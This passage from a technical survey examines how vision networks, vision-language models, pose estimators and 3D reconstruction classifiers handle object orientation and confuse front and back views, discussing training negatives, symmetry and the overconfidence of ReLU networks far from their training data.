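Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 newer networks with a similar method. They rotated 17 objects about one axis at a time, kept them at a normal size, and used both natural and grey backgrounds. Accuracy was on average 29.5% lower for unusual poses than for objects within 10 degrees of upright, with drops ranging from 14.5% to 45.5%.

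The best result came from Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large network trained on 300 million images. More data did not help on its own. A smaller network trained on the same images did no better than many trained on far fewer, and networks trained on 3.6 billion images did not beat EfficientNet-L2. Even the best network made errors that people would probably avoid, such as mistaking a cannon for a harp.

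Abbas and Deny left out rotations that produce familiar pictures, so these percentages do not cover opposite views of every object. For example, they did not turn the truck about its vertical axis, since trucks commonly appear from all sides. Among the rotations they tested, accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees, probably because a half turn gives many objects nearly the same outline again, mirrored or upside down, as in the cabinet example. That similarity helps a network name the object but makes the two views harder to tell apart.

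Abbas and Deny also tested networks on footage that people filmed while walking around everyday objects, drawing 1,000 images from each of ten categories. Accuracy averaged 5.2% lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large collections showed almost no drop. The people filming may have missed the strangest angles, but a mobile robot would move around objects in a similar way, and these views caused little trouble for naming objects.

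In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) also tested people and vision-language models, which take both images and text. Each test showed one of 51 objects and offered two names, so guessing would score 50%. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time scored 98.9%. Five networks built only for vision averaged 67.1%, down from 99.6% on upright objects. Among the vision-language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%, GPT-4o 84.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%.

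The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because another network, EfficientNet, had already failed on nearly half of the rotated images. On the rest, the five vision networks averaged 80%, still well below the human score. Gemini's result shows that strange poses were no longer a general obstacle by 2024. Ollikka and colleagues could not say whether Gemini processes images differently or had seen more varied images in training.

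### Telling which way an object faces

A network that ignored viewpoint could get a perfect score on all of these naming tests and still be unable to tell the front of a cabinet from its back. Good naming results are therefore weak evidence that a network can recognize orientation.

*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (March 2026 version) directly tests how well 24 vision-language models judge orientation, using multiple-choice questions. One task asks whether an object faces towards the camera, away from it, left or right. On the broad version of this task, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash got 63% right, while guessing would get about 20%. Across all the tasks, which also include mental rotation and comparisons between objects, no model averaged more than 54.2% on broad categories or 45.0% on finer distinctions. In a smaller comparison with fewer answer options, human experts scored up to 92%, and the best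 commercial model scored roughly 20 points lower.

These accuracy figures count a complete reversal the same as a quarter-turn error, so they don't measure how often models confuse front and back. Still, models did better on people and animals than on furniture and containers, probably because a face shows which way the subject is pointing and something like a cabinet has no such cue.

According to the researchers, the weakness arises because most of these models learn to see by matching pictures to captions. A caption such as "a wooden chair" fits the chair from any side, so training rarely penalises a model for ignoring orientation. Further training supports this account. After training on about 27,000 examples of orientation questions, a small open model gained 37 to 43 percentage points on questions it had not seen, so much of the information it needed must already have been in the images.

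Even flat symbols can cause systematic reversals. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested commercial versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on charts of symbols that point in different directions. The models made 10,416 errors. For each model and reasoning mode, between 53% and 80% of the errors went to a single direction. In its fast mode, Claude made 811 errors and answered "down" in 80% of them, mostly on a chart where every symbol pointed up, which is a 180-degree error. Because the symbols are flat, with no hidden sides and no change in camera position, this result doesn't show how often a model would confuse two sides of a solid object. Its cause may also have nothing to do with missing negative examples.

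Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. According to the published evidence, the best model was close to human accuracy at naming objects in strange poses by 2024, but models were still unreliable at judging which way an object faces in 2026.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

The theorem of Hein and colleagues, that a ReLU network makes confident predictions far from its training data, has a short proof.

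As long as no unit switches between passing its input on and returning zero, the whole network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants. The possible combinations of these states divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Inside one region, the logit of class k for an input x is

f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

Here a_k is a constant and v_k is a list of weights, one for each pixel. The product v_k · x multiplies each pixel value by its weight and adds up the results.

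Now multiply every value in x by a number α and let α grow. The inputs αx lie on a straight ray that leads away from zero. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it, so the ray cannot leave a region and later return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on,

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

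As α increases, the constants stay the same while the other term grows. The class with the largest v_k · x therefore ends up with the highest score, and its lead over the other classes grows linearly with α.

A network with several classes converts logits to confidences with the softmax function, which reduces to the sigmoid when there are two classes. If class 1 is the one that pulls ahead, its confidence is

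1 / (1 + e^(−(f_1 − f_2)) + e^(−(f_1 − f_3)) + …)

with one term for each other class. As the gaps grow without limit, the terms shrink to zero and the confidence tends to 1.

The argument works only if one class grows faster than all the others. Two classes could tie for fastest, but if no two classes have identical weights in a region, ties happen only in exceptional directions. The theorem therefore covers almost every ray.

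Suppose there are only two classes, with logits 0.3α and 0.1α + 2 in the last region. The first logit exceeds the second by 0.2α − 2. Confidence in the first class is 0.5 at α = 10, 0.99 at α = 33, and 0.99995 at α = 60. With temperature scaling by a constant of 2, confidence would still reach 0.99, but at α = 56.

### Training for low confidence

Since adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't help, Hein and colleagues changed the training. They added noise images, made by shuffling the pixels of training photographs or drawing pixels at random and then blurring the result. For these images, the network should spread its confidence evenly over the classes. The loss becomes

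average cross-entropy on training images + λ × average penalty on noise images

where the penalty is the logarithm of the highest class confidence and λ sets how much it counts. With λ = 1, half of the images in each training step are noise.

A network can learn to give low confidence on these noise images but still give high confidence on slightly different ones. At each step, a second version of the method therefore searches for changes to each noise image, within a fixed limit per pixel, that raise the network's confidence as much as possible. It then applies the penalty to the altered image.

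Hein and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The table gives the average confidence in the top-scoring class, which would be 0.1 for a completely unsure network.

| Input | Standard training | With noise images | With altered noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
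| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100, a set with other categories | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

The error rate on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. The method worked on noise and helped with house numbers, but it did not help with photographs that share the general structure of the training images. A photograph of the back of a cabinet has far more in common with the classifier's training images than a photograph of a classroom has with CIFAR-10, so there is little reason to expect this training to lower the classifier's confidence on the cabinet photograph.

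An alternative is to give the network an extra class that means "none of these". An ordinary extra class, trained on unrelated images, carries no guarantee, because its logit also grows in a straight line and another class may grow faster. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solved this with a different formula for the extra logit:

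extra logit = w · G(x)² + b

G(x) denotes the features the network computes just before its final layer. The formula squares each feature separately, and the weights w must all be positive. The ordinary logits grow at most in proportion to the features, while the extra logit grows with their squares. For a ReLU network, the extra class therefore has the largest logit far enough along almost any ray.

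Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images and tested it on five image collections. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the genuine test images, then measured how many foreign inputs the detector accepted. When they multiplied random inputs by 10,000, standard networks accepted at least 99.4% of them, while the new method accepted none.

They also tested inputs within the normal pixel range, mostly photographs and drawings from other collections. When trained on CIFAR-10, the standard network accepted 51.1% of these inputs, and the new method accepted 6.0%. But a network with an ordinary extra class and no squared features accepted 5.7%. For realistic images, the improvement seems to come from training on unrelated images, with the guarantee about distant inputs adding little.

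### How much the theorem explains

Hein and colleagues also tested the effect of limiting pixel values to their valid range. They scaled up noise images until the CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of about 8, and then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. The standard network gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of these images. When training included altered noise images, the share was 3.4%. A network can therefore be highly confident about meaningless inputs even within the valid pixel range, which the proof doesn't cover.

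Multiplying an image by α makes it brighter and increases its contrast, whereas turning a cabinet changes which surfaces the camera sees. After a 360-degree turn the image is the same as at the start, so the views form a closed loop of ordinary photographs in the space of all images. The theorem implies nothing about the classifier's output anywhere on that loop, including whether it will choose "yes" over "no" for the back of the cabinet.

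The remedies based on distance have the same limitation. In the two-cue cabinet example, the squares of the cues are 1 and 0.04 from both the front and the back. An extra logit that used these squares would be identical for both views, so no choice of positive weights would make it reject only the back.

The theorem does not apply to some networks. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values, keeps the logits bounded however large the input becomes. Many current vision networks use it. But a bounded logit can still be high enough to make a network nearly certain. To explain why a network accepts a particular unfamiliar view, we have to look at what it learned from the views in its training data.

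### What networks learn from a few views

*Investigating the Nature of 3D Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Siddiqui, Krueger and Breuel, 2023) studied recognition from unfamiliar angles using up to 10,000 computer-generated paperclips, each a different bent wire. The network had to identify the individual paperclip. It was trained on images of each one from a few angles around its vertical axis, then tested on all angles.

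With one or two training views, the network recognised paperclips only from angles close to those views, as expected if it just compared the test image with stored pictures. With three or more views spread evenly around the circle, it also recognised many views in between, which picture matching can't explain. But it had not built a full 3D model of each paperclip, which would have let it recognise the object from any angle after a few views. Even with 12 views around the vertical axis, it failed when the paperclip turned about a different axis. Tests with computer models of chairs gave the same pattern.

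In another experiment, Siddiqui and colleagues took all the training views from within 30 degrees of the front and increased their number from 2 to 21. The network still failed outside that range, because the extra views only showed angles within the range already covered.

Training on a wider range of angles helped, especially with many different objects. When the network trained on views of each paperclip at −60, 0 and 60 degrees, increasing the number of paperclips from 10 to 10,000 greatly improved recognition between 100 and 260 degrees, a range with no training views. The network must have learned something about rotation from the whole collection that it could apply to each paperclip.

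Wire figures are a special case because, from a distance, a bent wire seen from behind looks like the mirror image of its front, and the training procedure included random mirror images. A cabinet hides its far side, so its front gives much less information about its back. The test also counts failures to recognise the same object, whereas the cabinet classifier's error is treating two sides as the same.

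Siddiqui and colleagues recommend collecting views around a whole axis of rotation rather than more views from a limited part of it. For a front-of-cabinet classifier, that would mean photographing the cabinet all the way round. The benefit of training on many objects suggests photographing other cabinets too. A network trained on separately labelled fronts and backs of hundreds of cabinets may need few back views of a new one.

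## Choosing among guessed object poses with MegaPose and Multi-SPARC

To grasp an object, a robot needs to know its full pose, and the object may be in any orientation. A common method, called render-and-compare, splits this problem into many yes-or-no questions. A program renders a 3D model of the object in many guessed poses and pairs each rendering with a photograph of the object. A classifier scores every pair, and the program keeps the pose with the highest score. A second network, the refiner, usually turns and shifts a pose in small steps until the rendering and the photograph line up.

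The object could face any direction, so the guesses must cover all sides of it, and nearly every search includes a view from behind. MegaPose and Multi-SPARC therefore train their classifiers on wrong views from all sides. Both systems still confuse some opposite views, so something other than missing negatives must explain those errors.

### MegaPose's 103 negatives

In *MegaPose*, Labbé, Birchfield and colleagues (2022) aimed to estimate the poses of objects that their networks had never seen in training. The networks can use a 3D model of a new object as soon as the user supplies it. To make this possible, they trained the networks on 2 million computer-generated images, using more than 20,000 object models. The classifier compares an image with a rendering of the object in a guessed pose and predicts whether the guess is close enough for the refiner to correct.

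To make a positive, the researchers start from the true pose and add a small random error, with a standard deviation of 15 degrees about each of three axes. To make the negatives, they place 26 cameras on an imaginary cube around the object, at the 6 face centres, 12 edge midpoints and 8 corners. The positive's camera is at one of the face centres. Each camera takes four pictures, rolled by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees around its line of sight. One of the resulting 104 renderings is the positive, and the other 103 are negatives.

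The cabinet's builders had collected only near misses, but here every other camera position is at least 45 degrees from the positive's, because the refiner can correct smaller errors. One camera is directly behind the object and accounts for 4 of the 103 negatives. Positives make up about 30% of the images in each training step. If the negatives are equally likely to fill the rest, a little under 3% of the training images show the object from directly behind.

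The search uses the same arrangement of views as training. A separate detector first marks the object in the photograph. The program then picks a random orientation, estimates the object's distance from the size of the detected box, and adds the other 103 views in the arrangement. It does this five times to produce 520 candidates, then sends the one the classifier scores highest to the refiner.

Labbé and colleagues measured accuracy by average recall, roughly the share of objects whose pose the method gets right, averaged over several error measures and tolerances. Increasing the number of candidates from 104 to 520 raised average recall by 11.4 points on five test collections. With only 104, the best candidate is often too far from the true pose for the refiner to correct. Increasing the number from 520 to 4,608 added only 0.9 points.

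Up to that number, MegaPose shows no sign of the eventual decline that Huang and colleagues found in best-of-N sampling. This may be partly because a finer grid adds good and bad candidates in about the same proportion.

Another experiment tested MegaPose's classifier on poses proposed by a commercial program, rather than on MegaPose's own guesses, for two collections of objects. Choosing among these poses by the program's own scores gave an average recall of 52.7 on one collection and 34.4 on the other. Zephyr, an earlier learned scorer, reached 59.8 and 45.8, and MegaPose's classifier reached 61.6 and 52.1. None of these experiments leaves out the distant negatives, so it is unknown how much those negatives contribute.

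### A bowl upside down and a pair of scissors

MegaPose fails most often because its classifier chooses a pose too far from the true one for the refiner to correct. Labbé and colleagues give two examples. The system sometimes got a plain red bowl the wrong way up, because the bowl looks much the same upright and upside down. It also sometimes swapped the handles of a pair of scissors, which are slightly different sizes. In both cases, the outline of the wrong pose closely matched the photograph.

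Turning a bowl upside down is a half turn about a horizontal axis, so it isn't strictly an opposite view, but it poses the same difficulty. The training negatives included upside-down renderings, but not of this particular bowl or scissors, so the network had to apply what it had learned from other objects. For the scissors, it had to detect a small difference in the handles, similar to the faint cue in the cabinet example. More negatives of the same sort might help the network use that difference, but the difference would still be small.

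### When identical images carry both labels

Some objects, such as a plain box whose front and back are the same, have no distinguishing detail. When the camera is level with the box, a rendering from the front and one from directly behind are identical, yet MegaPose's training procedure labels the first "yes" and the second "no".

Labbé and colleagues designed the classifier to work without information about which objects are symmetric, which large collections of 3D models seldom include. They argue that a classifier handles symmetry implicitly because it can score several poses as correct. In use, two identical renderings do get the same score, but the training labels mark only one of them as correct.

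As with the cabinet's indistinguishable views, the confidence that such labels teach is the share of the identical images labelled "yes". The positive takes up 30% of the training images. If the 103 negatives share the other 70% equally, each of them takes up about 0.68%. If k of the negatives look exactly like the positive, then

confidence = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.0068 k)

| Object, seen from its own level | Negatives identical to the positive | Confidence taught |
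|---|---|---|
| Cabinet with distinct sides | 0 | 1 |
| Box with the same front and back | 1 | 0.98 |
| Post with four identical sides and a distinct top | 3 | 0.94 |
| Plain ball, ignoring its apparent size | 103 | 0.3 |

For the box, the contradiction matters little, because the positive appears about 44 times as often as its twin. The figures for the box and the post also describe the worst case. When the camera looks down on the box, the matching view from the other side falls between the cube's cameras, so the nearest negative is similar to the positive but not identical.

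The search is also little affected. Identical renderings get equal scores, so the program may pick either, and either is right. Views that are wrong carry only the label "no", so they still rank lower. *Towards Symmetry-sensitive Pose Estimation* (2026) describes how the error measures in BOP, the standard benchmark for this task, also allow for the ambiguity of symmetric objects.

Confidence would not mean the same thing for every object. A correct pose would score 0.98 for the box and 0.3 for the ball, so no single threshold for accepting a pose would suit both. Training also never settles, because each copy labelled "no" still produces a gradient close to the maximum when the confidence is 0.98. A large network might then learn accidental differences between training images.

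A network that outputs a pose directly can do much worse than a classifier. When two opposite orientations fit the same image equally well, their average is a quarter turn from both. Labbé and colleagues tried replacing their classifier with such a network, and it collapsed during training. They suspected that symmetric objects were the cause, but also thought the network might have had trouble inferring a 3D shape from six pictures of the object.

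### How SPARC and Multi-SPARC choose a direction

*SPARC* (Langer, Bae and colleagues, 2022) fits 3D models of furniture and other objects to single photographs of rooms. It projects a sample of points from the model's surface into the photograph, along with the direction the surface faces at each point, which is faster than rendering complete images. A network compares these with depths and surface directions estimated from the photograph at a limited number of pixels, then predicts how to move, turn and resize the model.

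Multi-SPARC, which *Sparse Multi-Object Render-and-Compare* introduced a year later, works similarly but fits up to five objects together. In both projects, the researchers found it hard to teach a network to correct rotations over the full circle. Multi-SPARC therefore trains only on starting poses within 45 degrees of the true direction around the vertical axis. After training, it starts from 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so one start is always within 45 degrees of the true direction.

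SPARC's classifier picks one of the four starting poses before any refinement, while Multi-SPARC refines all four poses three times each and then scores them. A pose counts as correct if its position is within 20 centimetres of the true position, its direction within 20 degrees and its size within 20%. When an earlier video frame gives the rough direction, one starting pose is enough.

The 45-degree limit mattered less than expected for the corrections. Over several rounds, the network could turn an object by more than 90 degrees, although it had never trained on an error that large. This may be because each round only had to bring the object a bit closer to the correct pose.

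The classifier has a harder task because it receives the results of all four refinements. Three of the starts are wrong by roughly a quarter turn or a half turn, and refinement may have corrected the position and size of those models but left them facing the wrong way. The examples used to train the corrections would prepare the classifier badly for this, because they all start within 45 degrees of the true orientation and most count as correct after a single correction.

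Multi-SPARC's developers therefore drew separate examples for the classifier from five regions around the true pose:

| Region | Largest random turn about the vertical | Largest shift along each axis | Largest size error | Extra turn added? | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10° | 13 cm | 13% | no | 40% |
| 2 | 10° | 13 cm | 13% | yes | 20% |
| 3 | 45° | 30 cm | 30% | no | 20% |
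| 4 | 45° | 30 cm | 30% | yes | 10% |
| 5 | 45° | 60 cm | 60% | yes | 10% |

The extra turn is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, each with equal probability. Regions 2, 4 and 5 contain 40% of the samples, and a quarter of these get the 180-degree turn. So about 10% of the classifier's training samples show the model facing roughly backwards. Half of those come from region 2, where everything except the direction is nearly right.

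Regions 1 and 3 alone would amount to the cabinet classifier's training set, with correct views and views up to 45 degrees off. Region 2 adds the examples missing from that set. *Sparse Multi-Object Render-and-Compare* includes them because its classifier has to choose among the four starts and would therefore meet such poses in use. The paper adds that the exact numbers don't matter, as long as correct and incorrect poses are roughly balanced and the examples cover the poses the network is likely to encounter. For an object without symmetry, nearly all of region 1 and a quarter of region 2 count as correct, so about 45% of the examples are positives.

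The labels also allow for symmetry. If a table looks the same after a half turn, the half-turned pose counts as correct, so identical images always get the same label. Training then pushes the confidence towards 1 for both poses, and a score of 0.9 can mean the same for a symmetric table as for an armchair. However, someone has to record each model's symmetries first, a step MegaPose avoids.

### Why Multi-SPARC got worse on displays

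In tests by their developers, SPARC placed 31.8% of objects correctly and Multi-SPARC placed 40.3%. The tests used 2,844 objects of nine kinds from ScanNet, a collection of indoor scenes. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 64.8% for chairs and from 24.6% to 44.8% for bins, but hardly changed for cabinets. For displays (screens and monitors), it fell from 17.8% to 5.8%, or from about 34 to 11 of the 191 tested.

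According to *Sparse Multi-Object Render-and-Compare*, the classifier struggles to tell forward-facing displays from backward-facing ones because the two look very similar in a sparse sample of pixels. This happens even though its training data included half turns.

That is plausible given how these methods represent a 3D model. The points sampled from the model have no colour, so the network can't match a dark screen in the photograph to a dark screen on the model. Langer and colleagues also project every sampled point, including those on the far side that a camera couldn't see. A display is mostly a thin panel, so a half turn swaps its front and back points, moving them only a few centimetres from where the others were. A half turn of a chair moves the backrest to the other side of the seat, which is easy to detect even with few points.

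However, sparse pixels can't be the whole explanation. In three versions of Multi-SPARC that differed mainly in how densely they sampled the photograph and the model, accuracy on displays was 4.7% with 2,000 pixels from the detected box, 2.6% with 200 and 7.3% with 50. These are about 9, 5 and 14 displays, so the differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest that more pixels helped within this range. SPARC also used sparse pixels, and it did three times as well. One difference is that SPARC also sampled 5,000 pixels from the whole photograph. A desk or wall beside a display can indicate which way the display faces, though neither team tested whether SPARC used such clues.

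The drop is also larger than guessing would explain. A classifier with no useful evidence would choose correctly between front and back half the time, so even if SPARC had never confused the two, guessing would have cut its 17.8% only to 8.9%. Multi-SPARC's score is lower than that, which suggests that its classifier may have favoured the wrong side or that other errors on displays also increased. A placement counts as correct only if its position, size and direction are all right, so the published percentages can't separate these possibilities.

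Methods with more evidence did better on displays. ROCA, which matches the object's pixels densely to points on the model, placed 24.6% of them correctly, and Vid2CAD, which combines several views from a video, placed 33.0%. But when Langer and colleagues gave SPARC the whole image instead of a sparse sample, its overall accuracy fell from 31.8% to 25.0%, because the network overfitted to peculiarities of the training images.

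Multi-SPARC also reports that the classifier's score is well calibrated, much better than the detector confidence that earlier methods relied on. It measures calibration over all the objects together, and displays make up only 7% of them, so a good average can hide a category in which the classifier often scores the wrong side higher.

### Ranking candidates against one another

Later pose estimators changed how the scoring works. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed *FoundationPose* to start from guesses spread evenly around the object and refine each one. Its scoring network first compares each rendering with the photograph, as MegaPose does, then compares the results across all the candidates before scoring each one. The researchers reasoned that an absolute score for a single pose is hard to learn, and that the other candidates provide useful context.

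They trained the network on pairs of candidates, with the loss

loss = max(S(negative) − S(positive) + α, 0)

where S is the score and α is a fixed margin. If the positive beats the negative by at least α, the loss is zero. With a margin of 1, a positive that scores 2.0 and a negative that scores 1.5 give a loss of 0.5. The positive must be close to the true orientation, while the negative can be any other candidate. Wen and colleagues leave out pairs in which both poses are far from the truth, because it is unclear which of the two should win. As the candidates start from all around the object, wrong views from every side appear among the negatives without a separate sampling scheme.

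This loss also responds differently to contradictory labels than MegaPose's cross-entropy loss does. Suppose that one candidate shows the front of the plain box and another shows the identical back, but only the first counts as positive. The network gives both the same score, so the loss on the pair is always α. Raising or lowering that score doesn't change the loss, so the pair has no effect on training. Cross-entropy would instead lower the network's confidence in both candidates. However, ranking scores have no fixed meaning, so a high score shows only that a candidate ranked above the others.

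On a set of household objects, removing the comparison between candidates lowered accuracy from 91.5 to 89.1 on a strict measure and from 97.4 to 96.7 on a lenient one. The strict measure checks that every point of the object is in the right place. The lenient measure matches each point to the nearest point on the surface, so it barely penalises a half turn that leaves the shape almost unchanged. The larger drop on the strict measure is consistent with the idea that the comparison helps with such reversals, but the strict measure also penalises many other errors.

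### Pose estimators in 2025 and 2026

*WAPR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still uses FoundationPose's scoring network to choose the final pose, but it introduces a new refiner that can correct errors of up to 90 degrees, so it can start from far fewer guesses. Its most accurate version reached an average recall of 84.5% on the seven main collections of the BOP benchmark. When both used the same object detector, it scored 82.4% and MegaPose scored 62.8%.

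The fast version uses only 12 candidates: views from the four corners of a tetrahedron, with three camera rolls at each. Every viewing direction is within about 71 degrees of the nearest corner. Ignoring roll, both the true view and the opposite view are therefore within the refiner's range, so the scorer can still receive both a pose and its reverse.

Wang and colleagues also tested different ranges of error for training the refiner. Average precision on three collections was 68.7% when training included errors of up to 20 degrees, 81.8% with errors of up to 90 degrees, and 75.2% with errors of up to 180 degrees. Opposite views share little visible surface, so the refiner can learn little from them about the size and direction of the correction. This is not a reason to avoid training a classifier on opposite views, because the classifier only has to reject them and doesn't need to work out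 a correction.

Symmetry matters more when the range is wide. For the plain box, a guess that is 170 degrees off looks exactly like one that is 10 degrees off the other way, but the model would have to learn a very different correction for each. Wang and colleagues had people record the type of rotational symmetry for 944 scanned objects and used a program to locate the axes. Among equivalent versions of a pose, training always uses the one with the smallest rotation, which here is the 10-degree version. This raised average precision by 1.7 points, or by 4.2 points without a separate change to the loss that reduces the influence of very large errors.

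Their records also distinguish shape from surface pattern. A printed carton may have only one correct orientation, but the same carton in a uniform colour has several. When the researchers repaint an object in one colour for training, they use only the symmetries of its shape, so the label depends on whether the distinguishing detail is visible. However, they treat some pairs as equivalent even though the textures differ in small details. The refiner then doesn't have to find a barely visible difference, but it may also learn to ignore a detail that shows which way the object faces.

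Other researchers try to detect symmetry automatically. *Semantic Prior Guided One-View 6D Pose Estimation for Novel Objects* (2026) tests three possible mirror planes on a reference view of the object, and treats the object as asymmetric if even the best plane distorts it by more than 0.3 of its diameter. The check is geometric, so it could miss a difference that exists only in the printing. According to *A Geometry-Driven, Framework-Agnostic Optimization for Object Pose Estimation* (2026), researchers have made significant progress with common symmetric objects, but handling complex, continuous or partial symmetry uniformly is still an open problem.

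Some of the most accurate recent systems don't train a classifier to accept or reject poses. FreeZeV2, which came within 1.2 points of WAPR's best average recall, uses pretrained networks to extract features from the photograph and the 3D model, then looks for the pose that makes them match. *NovaSplat* (Floros, Sartinas and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method for objects without a ready-made 3D model. It builds the model from a short smartphone video, finds a rough pose by matching features, and then adjusts the pose until the rendering fits the photograph.

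NovaSplat still predicts reversed poses for some objects. Its average precision on 28 toy groceries ranged from 0.42, for an almost symmetric one, to 0.93. Floros and colleagues show three views in which the predicted pose is off by about 180 degrees although the rendering fits the visible edges tightly. The video had covered the object from all sides, and the system has no yes-or-no classifier that could have lacked negative examples. The pose adjustment settled on the reversed pose because small changes in either direction made the fit worse.

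## Opposite sides of symmetric buildings in 3D reconstruction

3D reconstruction programs build a model from photographs, whereas a pose estimator such as MegaPose starts from a finished one. If a reconstruction program confuses the front of a building with its back, the model comes out wrong. Researchers have trained classifiers to prevent this, but the negative examples needed for training, pairs of photographs that seem to show the same wall but actually show different ones, are scarce.

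### How matching folds two sides into one

The usual method, structure from motion, works out the camera positions and the 3D shape of the scene together. COLMAP, a widely used program, first picks out small distinctive patches in each photograph, such as the corner of a window, and looks for similar patches in the others. It then checks whether a single camera movement could explain the matches between two photographs and discards any matches that don't fit. By default, 15 remaining matches are enough to link the pair. It then adds photographs to the model one at a time and keeps adjusting the estimated camera positions and 3D points until they fit the photographs.

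Suppose a building has the same windows and columns on its north and south sides, and two people photograph it from 30 metres away, one on each side. The program matches the upper left window in one photograph to the upper left window in the other. These are different windows, but the geometric check doesn't detect the error because the two sides have the same layout, and the matches all fit a camera that has hardly moved. The program therefore places both cameras on the north side, and then does the same with the cameras for other photographs of the south side.

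In *Doppelgangers* (Cai, Tung and colleagues, 2023), COLMAP merged the opposite sides of the Arc de Triomphe and of the Brandenburg Gate into one, and did the same with the four sides of Big Ben's tower. Its models of several cathedrals had extra towers, domes or facades. The researchers tested COLMAP on 16 difficult photo collections, 13 of landmarks and three of other scenes with repeated objects, and it got all of them wrong. Requiring more than 150 matches fixed only five.

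Newer matching programs use trained networks, but these also match different surfaces that look alike. *XDG* (Chen, Southall and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training objective, which rewards finding as many repeatable matches as possible and gives little incentive to reject false ones.

### The same surface or a similar one

Cai and colleagues trained a classifier to check the links between photographs before reconstruction begins. It predicts whether two photographs show the same physical surface or different surfaces that look alike. Pairs that show the same surface are the positives, and look-alike pairs are the negatives, which the researchers call doppelgangers.

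Positive pairs are easy to find because visitors repeatedly photograph the same facades. But most buildings look different from opposite sides, so matching software never links photographs of those sides, and the pairs make poor negatives. When the sides do look alike, people also have trouble telling them apart, so the pairs are hard to label.

The labels came from Wikimedia Commons, a public photo archive in which contributors sort images into categories. Some category names include a direction, such as "North facade of Église de la Madeleine". Two photographs of a landmark could form a positive pair if they were taken from the same direction, or a negative pair if they were taken from opposite directions. The researchers kept only pairs in which COLMAP had found matches. This removed same-direction pairs that showed different details of one wall, and left negative pairs that COLMAP had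 wrongly matched.

The final dataset contains about 76,000 photographs of 222 sites and over a million pairs, of which 178,000 are negatives. Only 58 of the sites formed negatives naturally. The training set uses 42 of these, and the test set uses the other 16.

This training set is almost the reverse of the cabinet classifier's. Its negatives are pairs of opposite views, while two photographs taken from slightly different angles are usually a positive pair because they show the same surface.

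Some contributors had put photographs in the wrong category, perhaps because they had confused the sides. One such photograph can produce many false negative pairs, all with plenty of matches because both photographs show the same wall. To find these photographs, Cai and colleagues listed how many matches each photograph had with every other one, then compared the lists. If a photograph's category differed from those of the photographs with the most similar lists, they dropped its pairs.

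Compass words are also imprecise. In *MVDG*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found two pairs in the dataset that each differed in viewpoint by about 45 degrees but had opposite labels. A rule based on measured angles would avoid this, but Wikimedia's categories don't record angles.

### Making negatives with a mirror

The other 164 sites had plenty of positives but no natural negatives. Cai and colleagues noticed that the back of a building often resembles a mirror image of its front, so they made negatives by taking positive pairs and flipping one photograph in each from left to right. A tower on the left then appears on the right, so the two images can't show the same surface, although many small details still match.

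Here, mirroring an image is meant to change its label, like the edits to the sentences that Joshi and He studied. In training, mirroring usually adds variety without changing the labels, as when Siddiqui and colleagues mirrored their paperclip images at random.

The original training set had 73,000 pairs. Flipping added 92,000 from the 164 sites and 57,000 from MegaDepth, an existing collection of landmark photographs. Average precision on the 16 test sites rose from 93.6 to 95.2. Average precision is 100 if the classifier ranks every true pair above every false one, and about 50 if it ranks pairs at random and half of them are true.

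The test set contained no flipped images, so the improvement carried over to real photographs. But the larger training set also included many more buildings, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the extra negatives. Flipping can also produce bad labels. If a perfectly symmetric facade is photographed from directly in front, the mirrored photograph looks almost the same as the original, yet the pair is labeled as a negative. Xiao and colleagues report that flipping makes such pairs especially difficult.

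### Why the photographs alone were not enough

When the classifier received only the two photographs, its average precision was 64.7, not far above chance. Its negatives included thousands of opposite views, so missing negatives can't explain this result. Cai and colleagues suspected that the network couldn't find all the subtle cues in the raw pixels.

The researchers therefore also gave the network the results of a matching program. For each photograph, one extra image marks every distinctive point, and another marks the points that have a geometrically consistent match in the other photograph. A region with many distinctive points but few matches suggests that the two views differ there. On the Arc de Triomphe, for example, the matches between front and back cluster near the top, where the decoration repeats, and are sparse around the sculptures at the bottom, which differ. The researchers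 also roughly aligned the photographs so that the network could compare the same parts of both.

With these additions, but without the flipped pairs, average precision was 93.6. Without the alignment, it was 92.3. A classifier given only the maps of points and matches, without the photographs, reached 90.0. In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the maps made a predictive cue more available. The faint cue in the cabinet example also had low availability, but adding views of the back was enough to raise its weight.

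The final classifier, which was also trained on the flipped pairs, correctly classified about 88% of the test pairs at a threshold of 0.5. Cai and colleagues report 353 false positives and 210 missed matches, but these counts fit their evenly divided test set only if they are swapped. The classifier therefore accepted 14% of the negatives if the counts are correct as reported, or 9% if they are swapped.

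Some of the classifier's worst errors came from photographs that obscured or left out the differences between opposite sides of a building. It gave a score of 0.84 to opposite sides of a cathedral in Tallinn, where the camera angle made the differences hard to see. It gave about 0.75 to a pair of Washington Square Arch photographs in which shadow covered the details, and to a pair from Charlottenburg Palace in which a close-up cropped out most of them. More negative training examples would do little to prevent errors on pairs like these.

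### One bad link can spoil a model

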